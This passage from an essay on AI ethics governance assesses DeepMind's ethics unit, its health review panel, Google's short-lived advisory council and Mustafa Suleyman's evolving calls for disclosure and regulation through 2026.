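*How Can We Know if You are Serious* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) offers outsiders a way to tell a working ethics office from a symbolic one. An office is symbolic if a company advertises it as promoting ethical values but the office does not change what the company does, however sincere its staff are. The paper's main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers could have ignored their recommendations.

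Biddle and colleagues first ask whether an office works with research and development teams to put stated values into practice, and DMES probably did. It had full-time staff inside DeepMind, which described them as working closely with its AI researchers, and the bioethicist's duties included finding and implementing ways to reduce a project's risks. That is much more contact than Google's council would have had. Biddle and colleagues also look for specific requirements that an office imposes on other teams, but DeepMind published none from DMES.

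The next test is whether the office has power, which Biddle and colleagues define using a theory from the study of organisations. A unit has power only if it meets three conditions:

- **It copes with uncertainty that matters to the organisation.** DMES studied uncertain effects of AI, but it would meet this condition only if its advice influenced what DeepMind built or released. No public example shows that it did.
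- **The organisation cannot easily replace it.** DMES does best here. People who understand both ethics and machine learning, and can work with engineers, are hard to find.
- **It is central.** Its work has to connect with that of other units, and the organisation's main work has to suffer quickly if it stops. The name DMES disappeared without any reported disruption to DeepMind, which counts against it, although the work may have continued under other names.

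Investigators should also check an office's budget, staffing and access to information, because even a powerful office can be too small for its job. DeepMind did not publish DMES's budget. The fellows' freedom to speak was a safeguard, but its value depended on what they were allowed to see, and DeepMind did not say whether they could inspect its projects.

Biddle and colleagues argue that a company advertising an ethics office has a duty to answer questions about it, and that failing to answer is some evidence of ethics washing. This argument applies only weakly to DMES, because there is no known case of DeepMind refusing detailed questions about the unit's power. The fairest reading is that DMES was a real ethics office with no demonstrated power. Internal records of a project that DeepMind changed or dropped on the unit's advice would show it was more than symbolic.

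The same paper helps explain why such a unit might fade. An ethics office becomes important to a company when the public, governments or powerful insiders demand ethical conduct. In 2017 DMES had a co-founder's support and a recent scandal to respond to. But scandals pass, executives change jobs, and no law at the time required DeepMind to keep the unit.

### The case for a unit that only does research

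DMES could have been worth having even if it never stopped a project. Coyle argued that universities reward people for staying within one discipline, which makes it hard to assemble the mix of expertise AI ethics needs. A company can hire those people and pay for the work. Bostrom added that a single voice on these questions would be worrying, but that DeepMind was one among many.

Giving the unit a veto would also have had drawbacks. Eight people could not have reviewed everything DeepMind did. Staff who approve products have to handle commercial secrets, so the unit would have found it harder to publish everything and leave its fellows free to speak. Its staff would also have had a reason to defend their past approvals. A research unit can admit that a question is open, and anyone can use what it publishes. A hospital or police force, for example, could adopt the RSA jury's conditions without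 DeepMind's permission.

This defence works best for questions that affect the whole field, such as what the public will accept from automated decisions, and is weaker for questions about DeepMind's own products. A regulator or hospital can act on research about a product only if the researchers can examine it and publish what they find, and DeepMind never publicly committed to letting DMES do that.

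## What Suleyman later concluded about self-governance

In January 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame and several colleagues from the MIT Media Lab joined a private meeting between Suleyman and Joichi Ito, the lab's director. A month earlier the group had urged Ito to leave PAI. By Ochigame's account in The Intercept, Suleyman and Ito discussed how AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both said they had started out with better motives. In a message planning the meeting, Ito had defended Suleyman, recalling from their conversations during PAI's founding that Suleyman had meant it to be "much more substantive". Ito thought PAI was following the usual course of such organisations.

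Suleyman did not comment for the article. Ochigame was in the room, but the article quotes nothing Suleyman said there, and it is unclear which of the two men brought up the word. Ito's message is evidence of what Suleyman intended in 2016, as a sympathetic acquaintance remembered it, but not of what Suleyman thought of PAI by 2019.

Ochigame's complaint was about law as well as sincerity. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban its use. Ochigame argued that technology companies accept voluntary principles and mild rules, and that talk of ethics helps them avoid restrictions. Suleyman did not entirely fit this pattern, since he had already called for a ban on autonomous weapons and had spent years trying to get Google to accept limits on its control of DeepMind.

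### The talks with Google

The fullest account of that effort is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. He interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on Suleyman, who had become estranged from Hassabis.

Google had promised DeepMind an ethics and safety board in 2014. In August 2015 a safety board met at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the guests. That December Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, and Hoffman was an early donor. According to Mallaby, as quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis was angry because he believed the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross him".

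The meeting exposed a practical problem with outside oversight. People who know enough about AI to supervise a laboratory often have investments or ambitions in the same field, so a company that shows them its plans may be helping a competitor.

Suleyman and Hassabis then sought a more formal arrangement. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and three independents. If each member had one vote, the independents would decide any disagreement between the two companies, and Alphabet could lose six to three over a business it owned. The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", a new kind of business legally committed to the public good as well as to its owners.

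Google would not give up that much control, and had strong commercial reasons to refuse. It was paying for DeepMind's losses, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in 2016 that computing was moving to an "AI first" world. Under the plan proposed by DeepMind's founders, Google could have ended up funding research that others could withhold from it. *Book review* also describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, and suggests that Google's founders understood AI's future better than Pichai but were no longer active enough in the company to matter.

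Mallaby reports that Suleyman and Hassabis both came to call their negotiations with Google futile. They relied instead on their personal influence with the people who made decisions. Their criticism did not apply to PAI or DMES, neither of which had asked Google to hand over any control.

Personal influence has some advantages over a board, because an executive who is present when a product takes shape can object early and does not need to win a vote. But it depends on keeping the job and being persuasive. *Book review* concludes from Mallaby's book that Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but lacked the political skills to be effective. He left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at Google, and could not pass on whatever influence he had over DeepMind's projects to a successor. He co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 and joined Microsoft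 in 2024. Hassabis stayed, and is now Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

### The Independent Review Panel's last report

DeepMind's health division gave outsiders more freedom than the safety board did, but it gave them no votes. In July 2017, Suleyman explained his choice of reviewers in an essay for the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. He had not known any of them beforehand, and wanted people with a reputation for integrity "who could be angry and critical". He thought the company needed people "to yell at us". DeepMind's lawyers had to be convinced, but the reviewers signed a simple pledge instead of a confidentiality agreement.

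DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year, which it could spend on any experts without the company's approval. Hetan Shah, who directed the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should copy the arrangement. In a post on DeepMind's website that month (DeepMind, 2017), Suleyman promised to keep inviting "people of integrity" to challenge its work.

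In its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel looked beyond data protection to how the business would make money. The panel thought DeepMind might earn its profits abroad after learning from the NHS, promote Alphabet's brand, encourage hospitals to use Google's cloud storage, or run the division as a kind of charity. The reviewers had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they read restricted its use. But DeepMind had not settled its plans, and the panel urged it to publish what it was proposing.

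The reviewers also looked at the promise that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. A breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud, which some people might see as breaking that promise. The reviewers accepted that the cloud was secure and asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

The panel's most important question was whether DeepMind's promises would last. Alphabet might order the division to break one, or a new chief executive might drop commitments that went beyond what the law required. The panel recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments reliable "in the event of a leadership change or decisions taken by their owners".

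DeepMind did not really answer this. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" and offered more clarity about the binding contracts with hospitals. But the panel had already accepted that contracts and regulations would still apply, and was asking about the promises that no contract covered.

Google's takeover of the division five months later settled the matter. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) called the move "a major milestone" and said hospitals would keep strict control of patient data. Their announcement did not mention the panel, which Research Professional News reported would close. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said the panel focused too heavily on the UK to suit an international business.

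This had some merit, because nine people chosen largely for their knowledge of British healthcare would have struggled to judge a hospital project in another country. But DeepMind could have recruited reviewers elsewhere. The panel had also just written twelve principles for health technology companies that it said should apply worldwide. DeepMind had agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year, but the panel ended before it could do so a second time.

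The Information Commissioner's Office, by contrast, told Silicon UK that it expected the measures from its audits to remain in place after the move. Google could end DeepMind's voluntary arrangement but still had to comply with data protection law.

### Did the reviewers have the wrong incentives?

Mallaby takes a less favourable view of such panels and thinks their members had distorted incentives. One possible reason is that a reviewer who praises a technology company may look captured by it, while one who finds fault looks independent and risks little. DeepMind was also paying people to publicise its weaknesses, which competitors without a panel did not have to do. If openness brings a company mostly bad headlines, its managers may decide they would have been better off not inviting reviewers.

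But Suleyman had asked for public criticism and picked people who were likely to provide it, so he had little reason to complain when they did. Their 2018 report also doesn't read as if they were determined to look tough. The reviewers called DeepMind's decision to create the panel "brave", were satisfied that the company's projects addressed important medical problems, and praised its plans to publish its algorithms. They warned that if DeepMind kept quiet, people would probably suspect "an undisclosed profit motive or a hidden agenda", but immediately added, "We do not believe this to be the case". They also suggested a way to avoid the problem.

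The panel's incentives could just as easily have made it too gentle, because DeepMind selected its original members, paid its costs and could end its work. The best evidence that the panel was useful is that it identified the main weakness in DeepMind's promises months before Google took over. Mallaby's reading would be more convincing if he could point to a criticism that the panel exaggerated or made for show, but the 2018 report contains no obvious example.

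Although Mallaby has doubts about panels, he argued in an interview published by Chatham House as *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that governments urgently need to regulate the technology.

### Google's advisory council

Google's next experiment with outside advice failed for a different reason. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (26 March 2019), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced a group of outside experts to complement the company's internal reviews. Complaints began immediately about one member, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation. According to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), another member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew four days after the announcement, and Google staff started a petition the next day.

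On 4 April Google ended the council and updated Walker's page to say that it "can't function as we wanted". The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) reported that the council's members had never met, so we can learn little from it about whether Google would have taken its advice. It does show how hard it is for a company to choose people who will speak for the public. Google may have wanted a range of political opinion, but many of its employees thought James's views on transgender people disqualified her. An elected government faces the same disagreements, but voters can replace it.

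### Suleyman's proposals in 2023

By 2023 Suleyman was proposing much more government involvement than he had at DeepMind. In *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar that year, he argued that societies need to be able to "contain" powerful technologies, meaning to monitor them, limit them and, if necessary, shut them down. He thought no single measure would be enough, so he proposed several, including technical safety research, audits, control over the supply of advanced chips, better-run companies, national regulation and international treaties.

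The book also went further than Suleyman's earlier articles by calling on governments to license the developers of the most advanced systems and hold them to binding safety standards. A regulator can revoke a licence, whereas PAI and DMES had nothing comparable to withdraw. He still expected companies to help from the inside, and presented law as one part of containment.

That October, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, proposed an international body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC is a United Nations body whose scientists assess published research and report to governments. It does not set emissions limits or punish countries that exceed them. An AI version would likewise tell governments what the technology can do, what risks it poses and how fast it is changing.

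Like PAI, such a body would have no power of enforcement, but it would answer to governments instead of depending on companies for money and members. It could also help a licensing authority, which has to know what a model can do before deciding whether to allow it. The analogy with climate science is weakest on access to evidence. Climate researchers can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is inside the company that built it. An AI panel would need companies to cooperate voluntarily, or a law requiring them to.

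### Regulation and disclosure in 2026

In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the risks companies were taking, Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, "Now's the time for coordination." By coordination he meant laboratories "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He added that the industry did not sufficiently agree that technology should serve humanity, and that nobody should create something they cannot control. A week later, Gao (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, reported his view that people should not automatically think of regulation as bad.

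Suleyman was more cautious about the details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just committed to giving independent evaluators permanent access to the company, similar to an employee's. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had discussed the idea for years but still had to find a neutral third party, decide what the evaluators would do and when they would start, and work out the details with regulators. DeepMind's experience with Musk and Hoffman suggests that these problems are real, though they are also easy reasons for delay. Suleyman would not say whether Microsoft was involved in a safety pact that other laboratories were preparing.

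His position had hardened by the end of November. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) reported his view that if a company cannot align an AI system, meaning make it reliably act as people intend, it "should not build it". In the same week he told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

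One argument for legislation is that companies may be unable to agree to slow down on their own. Herrera noted that AI executives have said they would need the government's consent, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. PAI avoided this problem in 2016 by publishing nonbinding recommendations.

Some critics suspect that large companies want regulation for selfish reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Ochigame, whose politics are very different, made a similar point in 2019, writing that some large firms might prefer mild regulation to none. The objection is stronger against rules that impose the same paperwork on every developer than against a rule that applies only to the most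 capable models, which few small companies can afford to build.

### What changed after 2016

Suleyman now asks more of companies than he did when he helped to start PAI. Its members supplied money, staff and advice. He now wants companies to disclose information to third parties, which could reveal commercial secrets and give a government grounds to stop a release. His main worry has moved from inequality and bias towards losing control of AI. His support for regulation is less of a change, since he was already asking for some binding rules in 2018.

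Other laboratories have moved in the same direction. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis had suggested in July that such a body could resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). US brokerage firms pay for FINRA, but it can fine and expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. With similar powers, the new body could do far more than PAI. The hedge fund executive David Siegel had proposed the same model to Ito in 2018 for search and social media companies. Ito replied that he had concerns about self-regulation and that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups.

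Companies still make most of the rules themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which it can rewrite. On 29 September AI laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". By early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Suleyman had not said which third parties should receive companies' disclosures, or what should happen to a laboratory that refused to make them.
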